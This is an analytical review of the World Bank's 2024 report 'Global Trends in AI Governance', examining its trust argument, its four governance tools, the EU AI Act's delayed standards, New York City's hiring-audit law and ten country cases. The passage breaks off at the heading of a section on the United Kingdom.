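# The World Bank's 2024 Report "Global Trends in AI Governance: Evolving Country Approaches"

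## What is the report, and who was it written for?

*Global Trends in AI Governance* (2024), by Sharmista Appaya and Jeremy Ng, is a World Bank report on how governments can steer the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). The World Bank lends to and advises low- and middle-income countries, many of which now have to decide whether to pass a law on AI, extend existing laws to cover it, publish voluntary principles, or wait. More than 70 countries had published an AI policy or initiative by the time the report came out. Binding rules were rarer, and the European Union passed its AI Act, one of the first laws to cover AI in every sector, only that year. Governments looking for a model therefore had almost no evidence of how well these approaches worked.

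Appaya and Ng wrote the report for policymakers in general, and much of it would be as useful to an official in Brussels as to one in Kigali. In about a hundred pages, they describe what a country needs before AI is of much use to it (electricity, internet access, computing power, skilled people), list the risks, group the available governance instruments into four types, and outline the approaches of ten countries. Their concerns, though, are often those of developing economies. Only 49% of people in low-income countries own a mobile phone. Many governments will buy AI systems but never build one. Some have no data protection law they could extend to AI, and a country with a small market has little influence over a developer on another continent. This audience has kept growing. National AI strategies are now spreading with particular momentum among lower-income economies, according to Stanford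 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI.

### Authors, status and dates

Appaya leads the Bank's AI business line, and Ng worked on the report as a consultant, both for the Digital Transformation Vice Presidency, the Bank's department for digital development. Five peer reviewers commented on the text. One, David Leslie, directs research on ethics and responsible innovation at the Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The other four are listed with job titles such as lead counsel and senior economist and no outside employer, so they were presumably Bank staff.

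The World Bank published the report, but its findings are "entirely those of the authors" and do not necessarily represent the views of the Bank, its directors or its member governments. The Bank also does not guarantee the accuracy of the data. Appaya and Ng say they do not intend to give legal, technical or strategic advice, and they describe their suggested process for policymakers as indicative only. Citing the report as World Bank policy would therefore overstate its authority, but the mistake is easy to make because the Bank promises "a practical roadmap for policymakers" on the report's web page.

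*Global Trends in AI Governance* (2024) appears under three different dates. A library copy of the World Bank's repository record gives the report's publication date as 5 December 2024, the World Bank's documents site lists it under 7 February 2025, and the World Bank's web page for it is dated 30 July 2025. The text describes the world as of 2024. A reader who relies on the web page's date will think the contents are more than half a year newer than they are, which matters because AI governance changes quickly.

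### Governance and regulation

Appaya and Ng use "governance" for the whole framework of laws, rules, practices and processes that keep AI development and use responsible. They use "regulation" more narrowly, for binding legal requirements on those who develop or use AI. A company's ethics code, a national statement of principles and a voluntary technical standard are all governance but not regulation. A country without an AI law may therefore still have AI governance, and whether to regulate is only part of what a government has to decide.

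The report soon departs from this usage. It calls all four of its tools "regulatory approaches", although two of them, industry self-governance and soft law, are not binding. Unless "regulatory" is read loosely, this classification contradicts the report's definition.

The line between binding and voluntary is also less clear in practice than the definition implies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) coded 101 governance instruments that apply to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can serve many different tasks. It counted 94 "must" requirements, most of them outside hard law. It also treated a "should" as enforceable only if the body that issued it had enforcement powers. That seems right, because companies take a recommendation more seriously from a regulator that can open an investigation than from an advisory council. Yet Appaya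 and Ng's definitions count both recommendations as voluntary.

### The trust argument

The report's central claim is that rules can help AI spread. Appaya and Ng try to show that policymakers don't have to choose between regulating AI early and letting a young industry grow, as some of them fear.

*Global Trends in AI Governance* argues that people will rely on an AI system only if they trust it and the institutions behind it, and that they have reason to do so only if safeguards are in place. Clear standards also let developers plan and invest with confidence, and let newcomers compete with established firms on equal terms. Without governance, the report argues, market forces and private firms would decide critical questions about the use of AI, possibly putting profit ahead of the public interest. The framework comes from the Bank's *World Development Report 2021*, which treated trust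 as a pillar of the data economy and divided policy into "safeguards" that prevent harm and "enablers" that encourage use. In *The AI governance balancing act*, a World Bank blog post introducing the report, Appaya wrote that governance and innovation are not "zero-sum" games, and that without trust the divide between countries that benefit from AI and those that do not will only grow.

The evidence for this is not very good, as Appaya and Ng partly admit. They call the empirical relationship between regulation and innovation "highly unclear", and support even that statement with only a 2019 press release from the UN human rights office on digital welfare systems and one academic paper. Unclear evidence weakens the case of officials who say that rules promote innovation as much as the case of those who say that rules kill it. Yet Appaya and Ng end the same paragraph by concluding that considered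 and agile regulation is "essential" for responsible innovation. That may well be true, but the evidence they give does not establish it.

One of the report's opening facts counts against its claim that rules help adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022, long before the EU passed its AI Act. Evidently many people will adopt an AI product without waiting for a governance framework. Appaya and Ng could reply that trying a chatbot carries little risk, and that trust matters more where a mistake could do serious harm and the person affected cannot check the answer, as with a diagnosis, a loan or a welfare payment. This is plausible, and it suggests a narrower claim, that rules help adoption where the stakes are high.

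The report's example from the Netherlands partly fits that narrower version. The Dutch tax authority used an AI tool to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits. Relying on indicators such as dual nationality and low income, the tool wrongly marked tens of thousands of families as fraudsters. Many fell into crippling debt, and more than a thousand children went into foster care. The case is strong evidence that a badly governed system can ruin lives, which is reason enough for safeguards whether or not they help AI to spread. But it provides little evidence about adoption. Better evidence would come from comparing similar countries with and without rules, or one country before and after a law, and the report contains no such comparison.

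The World Bank's later slides, *Emerging Global Trends in AI Governance* (2025), do not fill the gap. They list "varying public trust" among the obstacles in developing economies. They also list factors that predict heavier use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) after accounting for income, population and the share of internet users. These factors include broadband, internet speed, trade openness, English, literacy, digital skills and a young population, but no measure of regulation or trust. That omission proves little, since the analysts may not have tested such a measure. Still, a government that wants more AI use in the near term has firmer evidence for spending on broadband and skills than for passing a law, and would do better to justify the law by the harm it prevents.

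### Why AI is hard to govern

Laws take months or years to write, and AI changes in the meantime. Appaya and Ng call this the "pacing problem". Governments also lack people who understand the technology. Only 0.7% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada go to work for a government. Both countries are rich and have large universities, so a ministry in a low-income country is presumably worse off.

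AI is also hard to govern because its development and use cross borders. A developer may collect training data in dozens of countries, run the model on a cloud service in another, and depend on hardware and labour from several more. No single government sees the whole chain, and when something goes wrong it can be hard to trace the fault or to know which company to hold to account. Firms may move their riskiest activities to wherever the rules are weakest, which puts pressure on poorer states to loosen their own rules to attract investment. Or they may obey only the rules of their largest markets and ignore the rest. Appaya and Ng see international coordination as the remedy, provided that developing economies have a real say in it.

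Governments also have to decide when to act. Early on, a government does not know how people will use a technology or what harm it will do, so any rule is partly a guess. By the time it knows much more, companies and public services have built themselves around the technology and change has become expensive. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, and Appaya and Ng describe its two sides as an "information" problem and a "control" problem.

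The EU faced the information problem when it drafted its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, ChatGPT appeared the following year, and legislators had to make significant late amendments to deal with generative AI. The final law places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). This threshold is a proxy for danger, and it may become less reliable as training methods improve, because developers can then build equally capable models with fewer operations.

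Appaya and Ng offer two principles in response. Governments should treat governance as an iterative process, revising rules as they learn, and they should involve companies, civil society and the public in the decisions. This advice is sensible, but it is in tension with the trust argument. Part of the case for regulation was that firms invest with confidence when they know the standards they must meet, and changing standards give them less confidence. Appaya and Ng acknowledge the tension between adaptability and stability without resolving it. Constant revision and consultation also take staff and money, which their intended readers tend to lack.

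### What the evidence consists of

The report is a desk survey of laws, strategies and official guidance, along with academic papers and work by campaign groups and research institutes. Appaya and Ng report no interviews or data collection of their own. For several countries they rely on law firms that track legislation for clients. Their list of Nigerian laws that might apply to AI comes from White & Case, and their account of the three pillars of Chinese policy comes from Bird & Bird. These trackers are a reasonable guide to what the law says, but a weaker guide to whether anyone enforces it.

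The survey does not measure outcomes, such as whether a given law reduced discrimination or a given set of principles changed what companies did. Appaya and Ng write that it is "too early to definitively state that some approaches work better than others", and they decline to name best practices. That was a fair judgement in late 2024. Readers can use the report to find more options and learn their known drawbacks, but its judgements about which tool suits which country are reasoned opinion.

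Some of the report's material was already old when it was published. Appaya and Ng state that 31 countries have passed at least one AI-related bill since 2016. That figure comes from the 2023 edition of the AI Index, which covered 127 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence launches 2023 edition of AI Index*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) had been out since April, and Appaya and Ng cite it elsewhere for investment figures. Readers can't simply substitute a current number, because the 2026 series in Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) counts laws only in G20 countries, which leaves out most of the developing world. Counting laws is also a crude measure, since one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones.

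The other lapse affects the argument more directly. Appaya and Ng describe the final report of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that advised the UN on international AI governance, as "expected before the end of 2024", although the UN had published it in September. They rely instead on the group's interim report, including for the claim that market forces and self-regulation alone cannot direct AI towards the UN's development goals. Elsewhere they mention American procurement guidance from September 2024, so the updating was uneven. The editing was uneven too, and the published version still contains cross-references to "section [x]" and "box [x]".

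A slip in the introduction matters more to anyone quoting the report. According to the introduction, AI may add $13 trillion to the world economy by 2030 and raise global GDP by 1.2%. World output is somewhat above $100 trillion, so 1.2% of it is little more than $1 trillion. The two figures agree only if the 1.2% is extra growth every year for about a decade.

### Use since publication

The Bank itself has been the report's most visible user. Its 2025 slides repeat the report's four tools and six principles for designing rules, but list only three of its six difficulties. The slides are hosted on the website of the Caribbean Telecommunications Union, an intergovernmental body for communications policy in the region. They also advertise a training academy for directors and deputy directors in government departments, which suggests the Bank has readers like these in mind. The World Bank's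 *Data and AI* page still features the report next to a newer flagship publication. Outside the Bank, eTrade for all reposted Appaya's blog post as *The AI governance balancing act*.

Press coverage has spread the report and some of its flaws. In March 2026 the Egyptian magazine Business Monthly ran a long summary, *AI Governance Frameworks Driving Innovation, Ethics, And Global Economic Growth* (2026). It dated the report to December 2025, a year late, and repeated the report's $13 trillion and 1.2% figures side by side.

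Scholarly attention is harder to find. In September 2025, EconPapers, an index of economics research, listed no citations of the report. This is weak evidence of neglect, because legal and policy scholars mostly publish elsewhere, but no substantial published critique has yet tested the report's classification or its advice. Officials can compare the report with *Global Approaches to AI Governance* (2025), a United Nations Development Programme study of national and international legal frameworks that covers similar topics and came out eleven months later.

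## What are the four tools, and what is each good for?

The list of instruments is the most practical part of *Global Trends in AI Governance*. Appaya and Ng divide four tools into eight instruments and give examples, benefits and risks for each. They expect governments to combine several instruments.

| Tool | Instrument | Examples in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Industry self-governance | Private ethical codes and councils | Google's AI Principles, IBM's AI Ethics Board, the Partnership on AI |
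| Soft law | Non-binding international agreements | OECD AI Principles, UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI |
| Soft law | National principles | UK white paper of 2023, Australia's AI Ethics Principles |
| Soft law | Technical standards | ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management, IEEE 7001 on transparency |
| Hard law | New horizontal laws | EU AI Act, Council of Europe Framework Convention |
| Hard law | Existing laws | Data protection, equality, copyright and competition law |
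| Hard law | Targeted laws | New York City's Local Law 144, US controls on chip exports |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Regulatory sandboxes | Colombia's privacy sandbox, Singapore's AI Verify |

### Industry self-governance

Companies govern themselves by writing ethical codes and setting up boards to apply them. A code can change a product directly if staff must satisfy it before release, and it costs the state almost nothing. But Appaya and Ng object that many codes are too vague to settle a decision, that no outsider can enforce them, and that a firm can choose the most permissive principles it finds. They also warn of ethics-washing, where a company publishes commitments that change little about its conduct. They consider self-governance inappropriate for high-risk uses in finance or healthcare.

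Large technology firms, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, founded the Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2016 to work on responsible AI with academics and civil society rather than alone. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned in 2020, saying that civil society's role was shrinking and that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". This is one dissatisfied member's view, but the achievements that Appaya and Ng credit to the partnership don't include a member company changing a product. They are guidelines, studies, events and a database of AI incidents that is useful to outsiders.

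Google's AI Principles are a better test, because Google has since rewritten them. The 2018 version listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025, two months after the World Bank published its report, Google dropped the list. This doesn't prove that the pledge was ethics-washing, since a company has little reason to remove a promise that never constrained it. But Google needed nobody's permission to remove it, and a government that had relied on it would have had no remedy. Self-governance can therefore supplement public rules, but it is a poor substitute for them.

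### Soft law

The best-known international agreements on AI come from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. These agreements set out principles such as transparency and accountability but do not assign duties to anyone in particular. Appaya and Ng value them for making national policies more alike, especially when they come with money and technical advice.

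The World Bank report uses Chile as an example. UNESCO and Chile's science ministry assessed how ready the country was to use AI ethically, held consultations in June and July 2023, and made ten recommendations. In May 2024 the government launched an updated national AI policy and proposed an AI bill with risk categories. The assessment may have contributed to these steps, but Chile had already adopted a national AI policy in 2021 and might have updated it and proposed a bill anyway.

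National principles work in much the same way within one country. The UK's 2023 white paper set out five, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. The government kept them out of statute so that it could respond quickly to new technology. Appaya and Ng see such principles as a low-cost stopgap for governments that want to "wait and see", but only if the government has strong transparency requirements so that it can tell what companies are doing. Their table lists these requirements as mandatory. A mandatory requirement is hard law, so on the report's own terms, a government that waits and sees still needs at least one binding rule, a duty to disclose.

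Technical standards are also voluntary, but they have more effect than principles, partly because they are more specific. A set of principles may call for transparency without defining how to measure it. IEEE 7001, a standard from a professional body for engineers, defines measurable levels of transparency, so an assessor can test which level a system reaches. Companies also have more to lose by ignoring a standard, because their product may not work with other products, or customers may insist on a certificate that competitors already have.

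The main drawback of standards is that they are slow to develop. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually takes about three years to turn a proposal into a published standard. It works by consensus, so experts draft a text, national standards bodies comment and vote on it, and the drafters deal with objections. The result has wide support, but a standard proposed when ChatGPT came out would have appeared around the end of 2025, after developers had released several generations of better models. Long negotiations also favour large companies, which can pay experts to attend for years.

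### Horizontal law and the EU AI Act

A horizontal law gives people the same protection in every sector and makes clear to firms which uses are banned. But it takes a long time to write and a lot of staff to enforce. Broad terms keep the law relevant for longer but leave companies unsure what they must do, while precise terms go out of date.

The EU AI Act deals with this by sorting AI systems into four levels of risk, mostly according to their use:

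- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these uses outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The newest prohibition, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect this month.
- **High risk.** Systems that sort job applications, score exams or decide who gets credit are legal, but providers must first meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.
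- **Limited risk.** Providers mainly have to be open about the use of AI, for example by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters, video games and most other systems face almost no new duties.

General-purpose models have separate rules. Their developers must supply technical documentation, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect them from attackers.

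Appaya and Ng report five criticisms of the EU AI Act from academics and civil society, some stronger than others. One is that the Act could miss older software that does not learn, because it covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". But the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. Another is that the Act gives people affected by AI no enforceable rights. That was a fair complaint about the original proposal, but the law as passed lets people complain to a national authority and gives those affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation.

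Critics also say the Act's lists of uses may not cover new kinds of systems, although the Commission can add high-risk uses without a whole new law. They add that the Act combines product safety, consumer protection and fundamental rights law in ways that leave some matters uncovered, and that member states have little freedom to fill these gaps with their own rules.

The remaining criticism has held up best. Many of the Act's requirements are vague. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the Act leaves it to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out what that means. Appaya and Ng worried that these bodies lacked expertise in fundamental rights and gave civil society too little say. The more immediate problem was that the standards did not exist, which was foreseeable given how long ISO takes to produce its own. According to the European Parliament's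 *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then another in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, almost three and a half years after the request.

The EU responded by postponing the duties that depended on the standards. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products that already have safety rules apply from 2 August 2028. Most of the rest of the Act has applied since August 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen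 Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. A later deadline does not make a vague requirement clearer, whether or not one shares Raposo's view that the Act overregulates.

The report warns against copying the Act because it is a political compromise, written in the language of EU product law to give 27 countries a single set of rules. The delay adds a practical reason not to copy it. A country that copied the high-risk chapter in 2025 would have adopted duties that the EU was not ready to apply, and would have needed the same missing standards to interpret them.

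### Existing laws and targeted laws

Governments can often act sooner with laws they already have. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data through ChatGPT. The chatbot had been out for four months, and the EU would not pass its AI Act for more than a year. Among other things, the authority objected that OpenAI gave no privacy notice and had no legal basis for using personal data in training. It lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI had "addressed or clarified" the issues. Few of the report's other examples show a major AI developer responding to a regulator so quickly.

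The Italian authority could do this because it had a law and staff, and because the company wanted access to the Italian market. Existing laws also cover only the subjects they were written for. A data protection authority has no power over a model trained mainly on non-personal data, and it is still unclear how much copyright law will protect publishers whose articles developers have used for training. Appaya and Ng therefore want governments that rely on existing laws to monitor the gaps between them.

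Targeted laws cover one sector or one kind of AI. China, for example, has separate rules for recommendation algorithms and generative AI. Such laws can be precise, but they may become outdated quickly and leave companies with a patchwork of requirements. Appaya and Ng think these laws are particularly effective when an existing sectoral regulator enforces them.

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how much that last condition matters. It took effect in July 2023 and, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor calculate an "impact ratio" for each racial and gender group. This is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women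 is 0.75. The law does not cover other kinds of bias, such as age discrimination, and Appaya and Ng cite researchers who say its requirements for employers to stop using biased tools are too weak.

Very few audits have appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) counted nineteen in the first six months. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies (the largest in the United States) had one. Some of the others may not hire in New York or may not use a tool that the law covers. But employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company that publishes nothing is exempt or breaking the law.

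The city could have found out by checking, but it rarely did so effectively. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes its conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective", with faults in how the city handled complaints and reviewed companies. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city's agency had found one. These are potential violations in a small group of companies, so they don't give a citywide rate, but they suggest that the agency missed most of the violations it could have found.

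Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, says the agency now has a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decision-making one of his priorities. Enforcement may well improve. But the law achieved little in its first two years, even with an existing regulator to enforce it, because the regulator did not look for violations and reviewed poorly the companies it did examine.

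### Regulatory sandboxes

In a sandbox, a company tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The company gets advice on how to comply, and the regulator learns how its rules work in practice and whether they need to change. Appaya and Ng think this cooperative approach suits young AI industries, whose firms may struggle to meet strict legal duties without help.

Colombia's data protection authority runs a regulatory sandbox for AI projects. Its theme is "privacy by design and by default", which means building data protection into a product from the start and keeping protective settings on unless the user changes them. The authority advises companies on risks and can recommend changes to Colombian rules. Appaya and Ng describe these aims but report no results, so the case illustrates how a sandbox works but not whether it succeeds.

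The report's evidence on costs comes from a 2020 World Bank study of sandboxes for financial technology, of which Appaya was the lead author. That study found that sandboxes were "extremely resource-intensive" and took up staff whom regulators needed for other work. The report repeats this conclusion without giving budgets or staff numbers, which an official deciding whether to open a sandbox would want. It does offer a useful test: a sandbox makes sense if the regulator has a question that an experiment could answer. A sandbox would not help a regulator decide whether to ban social scoring, for example.

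Governments continue to set up sandboxes. The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) counts 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, up from the 31 that the organisation identified in 2025. Some of the increase is probably due to the organisation expanding its database. The total is also generous because it includes sandboxes in which AI is only one of several technologies, such as a Japanese scheme that also covers blockchain and robotics. EU countries will add more, although the deadline for each to have one operating has moved from August 2026 to August 2027.

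There is less evidence of what sandboxes achieve. The Datasphere Initiative found that products tested in them are often hard to bring into real-world use, especially in another country or under another regulator. Companies worry about confidentiality, intellectual property and liability. Some also value participation as a "badge of honor". This supports a concern in the World Bank report that customers may mistake participation for official approval and that firms outside the sandbox will unfairly lose business.

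### Do the categories hold?

Appaya and Ng list Singapore's AI Verify as a sandbox, but it has much more in common with technical standards and certification, which would make it soft law. It is a voluntary toolkit that companies use to run standardised tests on their AI systems and produce a report for users and others. Appaya and Ng describe most sandboxes as temporary, with industry and policymakers working together on each round of testing. A company can use a toolkit without a time limit and without working with policymakers. An official estimating costs should account for this difference, because a country can adopt a testing toolkit without assigning staff to supervise each company that uses it.

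Self-governance, soft law and hard law differ in who makes the rules and whether those rules are binding. A sandbox is a way of learning, and a government could use one to test a voluntary standard or a binding law. Because a sandbox can be used alongside any of the other tools, treating it as a fourth alternative to them is a little misleading.

Standards have features of both soft and hard law. They are voluntary, but under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to an official European standard counts as meeting the corresponding legal requirements. A company may prove compliance in another way, but it then has to make its own case, so most will presumably prefer the standard. Appaya and Ng call this arrangement a "hybrid", but their table lists standards under soft law. They class the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI as hard law, even though a country that joins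 can choose whether to apply its terms to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" instead.

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) offers a stricter classification. It covers only binding instruments and compares them on eleven points, including whether the law has passed, whom it applies to, how the state enforces it and what the penalties are. It also criticises frameworks that put ethical guidelines next to enforceable law, because citizens may then believe they have more protection than they do. This criticism applies to the World Bank report, which uses "regulatory" loosely. But the stricter classification is less useful to a government that is not ready to legislate, because it leaves out company codes, principles and voluntary standards. Binding rules also do not always last. President Trump revoked one of the paper's five cases, a US executive order, in January 2025.

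The eleven points are the better guide for judging a particular law because they at least cover enforcement and penalties. But they come from legal texts, and the text of Local Law 144 looked respectable. The law's weakness was in how city staff handled complaints and checked employers, which neither classification would have revealed.

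## What do the ten country cases show, and what has happened since?

Governments usually combine several policy tools, and the annex to *Global Trends in AI Governance* shows how ten countries do this. In about a dozen pages, Appaya and Ng sort each country's measures into "soft law / regulatory sandbox" and "hard law". The annex covers nothing later than 2024. Several of the measures have changed since then, and one of the most prominent no longer exists.

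| Country (income group in 2024) | Main non-binding measure in the annex | Main binding measure in the annex | Since the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil (upper-middle) | Sandbox pilot for AI and data protection | Data protection law; AI bill proposed | Senate passed the bill in December 2024; still in the lower house in November 2026 |
| United States (high) | Federal AI Risk Management Framework | 2023 executive order; chip export controls | President revoked the order in January 2025; no comprehensive federal law |
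| China (upper-middle) | Security standard for generative AI | Separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI | Amended Cybersecurity Law, which now covers AI, in force since January 2026 |
| United Kingdom (high) | White paper principles | Existing laws and regulators | No AI law by the end of 2025 |
| India (lower-middle) | Principles for Responsible AI | Data protection act, not yet in force | Act began to take effect in November 2025; guidelines that month saw no present need for an AI law |
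| Nigeria (lower-middle) | Draft national AI strategy | Data protection and cybercrime acts | Digital economy bill with AI rules before parliament in early 2026 |
| Singapore (high) | Model governance frameworks | Data protection act; rules for vehicles and medical devices | Voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026 |
| Rwanda (low) | National AI policy and ethics guidelines | Data protection and cybercrime laws | No AI law by the end of 2025 |
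| United Arab Emirates (high) | AI Ethics Principles | Data rules for autonomous systems in Dubai's financial centre | No general AI law by the end of 2025 |
| Estonia (high) | National AI strategy | EU AI Act | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 |

### Whom the sample represents

Five of the ten countries were low- or middle-income in 2024, by the World Bank's classification. Four of those five (Brazil, China, India and Nigeria) are among the seven most populous countries, so technology companies have good commercial reasons to obey their rules. The fifth, Rwanda, is the only low-income country and the only small developing economy in the annex, and its entry is one of the shortest. An official from Malawi or Laos will find little in the annex that resembles their own country's circumstances.

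Appaya and Ng do not explain in the annex why they chose these ten countries. Peru would have been a useful addition, since its congress passed an AI law in July 2023, well before most other countries.

The annex's two headings also leave out industry self-governance, one of the report's four tools, so a reader cannot tell whether any of the ten governments relied on company codes or what they did when the codes failed. The sorting is sometimes doubtful too. India's securities regulator issued a circular in 2019 on reporting requirements for AI systems in finance, which the annex lists as soft law. A reporting requirement from a regulator with power over the firms concerned sounds much more like hard law.

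Some entries were out of date or incomplete when the report came out. The Estonian strategy that the report calls "new" covers 2022 and 2023. The UK entry presents a private member's bill on AI as a sign of momentum, but the bill had lapsed when Parliament closed for the 2024 election. It also lists the Foundation Model Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute as separate initiatives, although the institute grew out of the taskforce. Singapore's entry omits the law its parliament passed in October 2024 against deepfakes of election candidates. None of these problems is serious alone, but a country's own documents are a safer source for its position.

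### Brazil: a detailed bill and a long wait

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 is the most ambitious proposal from a developing economy in the annex. It would require providers to assess their own AI systems and assign each to one of three risk levels. Systems with excessive risk would be illegal. High-risk systems, such as those used for credit rating, medical diagnosis and hiring, would need technical documentation, logs, reliability tests and measures against discriminatory bias. All other systems would still need basic transparency, data governance and security measures.

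The bill would also give affected people the right to demand an explanation of a decision and the correction of discriminatory bias, and they could consult a public database of impact assessments for high-risk systems. This partly answers the complaint that the EU's original proposal gave individuals nothing to enforce. The bill's weak point is that companies would assess their own systems and so decide which rules apply to them, as under New York's hiring law. A provider that wrongly put its system in the lowest level would stay out of the database that might have exposed the error.

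A central authority, probably the national data protection authority (ANPD), would interpret the law and issue rules under it. The executive branch would designate the central authority and make AI policy. Sectoral regulators would cooperate with the ANPD, and an advisory council would allow for public input.

Brazil's Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, five days after the World Bank published its report. Party groups had reached an agreement after nearly 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). An opinion article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) describes the vote as unanimous. Brazil then looked likely to have a law within about a year.

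Instead, the bill slowed down in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. A special committee held twelve public hearings between May and September 2025 (summarised in Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). Its rapporteur said the committee would vote on the bill, but it ended the year without doing so (Correio Braziliense, *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes*, 2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off a vote again, saying that deputies were still drafting the text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). The bill was still in the Chamber in early November (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026).

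Disagreements over payment for content and over the institutions that would govern AI seem to have made the bill harder to finish. The bill would require AI developers to pay rights holders, and Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026) describes a congressional council still debating payment for journalists and other content producers in August 2026. The government has also proposed a companion bill to create a national system for AI regulation and governance, so Brazil may not end up with the four-body structure in the World Bank report.

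Brazilian authorities have already acted on AI without the bill. In July 2024 the ANPD ordered Meta to suspend a new privacy policy that let the company train AI on Brazilians' Facebook and Instagram posts. Appaya and Ng report the order but not its outcome. The ANPD lifted it about two months later, after Meta agreed to notify users and give them an easier way to object. As in Italy's action against OpenAI, a regulator willing to use existing law won concessions from a large developer in weeks. More recently, Brazil's electoral court set strict requirements for the use of AI in the 2026 elections, which Startupi describes as an immediate challenge for companies.

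The Chamber has also advanced narrower bills. In June 2026 one of its committees approved a consumer rights bill that includes a right to human review of automated decisions and provides for discrimination audits, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). On 3 December the full Chamber passed a bill to stop large platforms from favouring their own products, according to Vilanova's *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (2026). Although that bill concerns competition and not AI specifically, it suggests that the Chamber can pass technology bills but has not agreed on the broader AI bill.

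The ANPD's sandbox is a less convincing example. According to the annex, the authority "launched" a pilot in October 2023, but the document Appaya and Ng cite is a call for public contributions to the sandbox's design. They also say that the pilot's effects were not yet clear. An official should treat it as a plan for a sandbox, and perhaps as a model for how to consult on one.

### The United States: governing by executive order

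The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in 2024 and still has none. It relied instead mainly on President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order directed federal agencies to use their existing powers on subjects from biosecurity to discrimination, and it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It also led to much of the other US material that the World Bank report covers, including guidance on how agencies should buy AI.

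President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than seven weeks after the report's publication. Three days later, he ordered officials to find and undo any measures taken under it that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. In April, new procurement guidance replaced the September 2024 version that Appaya and Ng describe. In June, the government renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An action plan in July focused on faster innovation, more data centres and exports of American technology.

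Some rules remained after the change. Courts can still apply laws against discrimination and fraud to companies that use AI, the government kept export controls on advanced chips, and states continued to pass AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the court challenges will take longer than the revocation did.

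This is probably the most useful case in the annex for a government deciding what form its rules should take. Appaya and Ng reasonably list the order under hard law, because it bound federal agencies. But a president could issue it without a vote in Congress, and the next president could cancel it the same way on his first day. Many developing economies also govern by decree. A decree may be the right choice when a country needs rules quickly, but companies have less reason to invest in complying if they expect a new government to cancel it.

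### The United Kingdom: testing with the developer's consent

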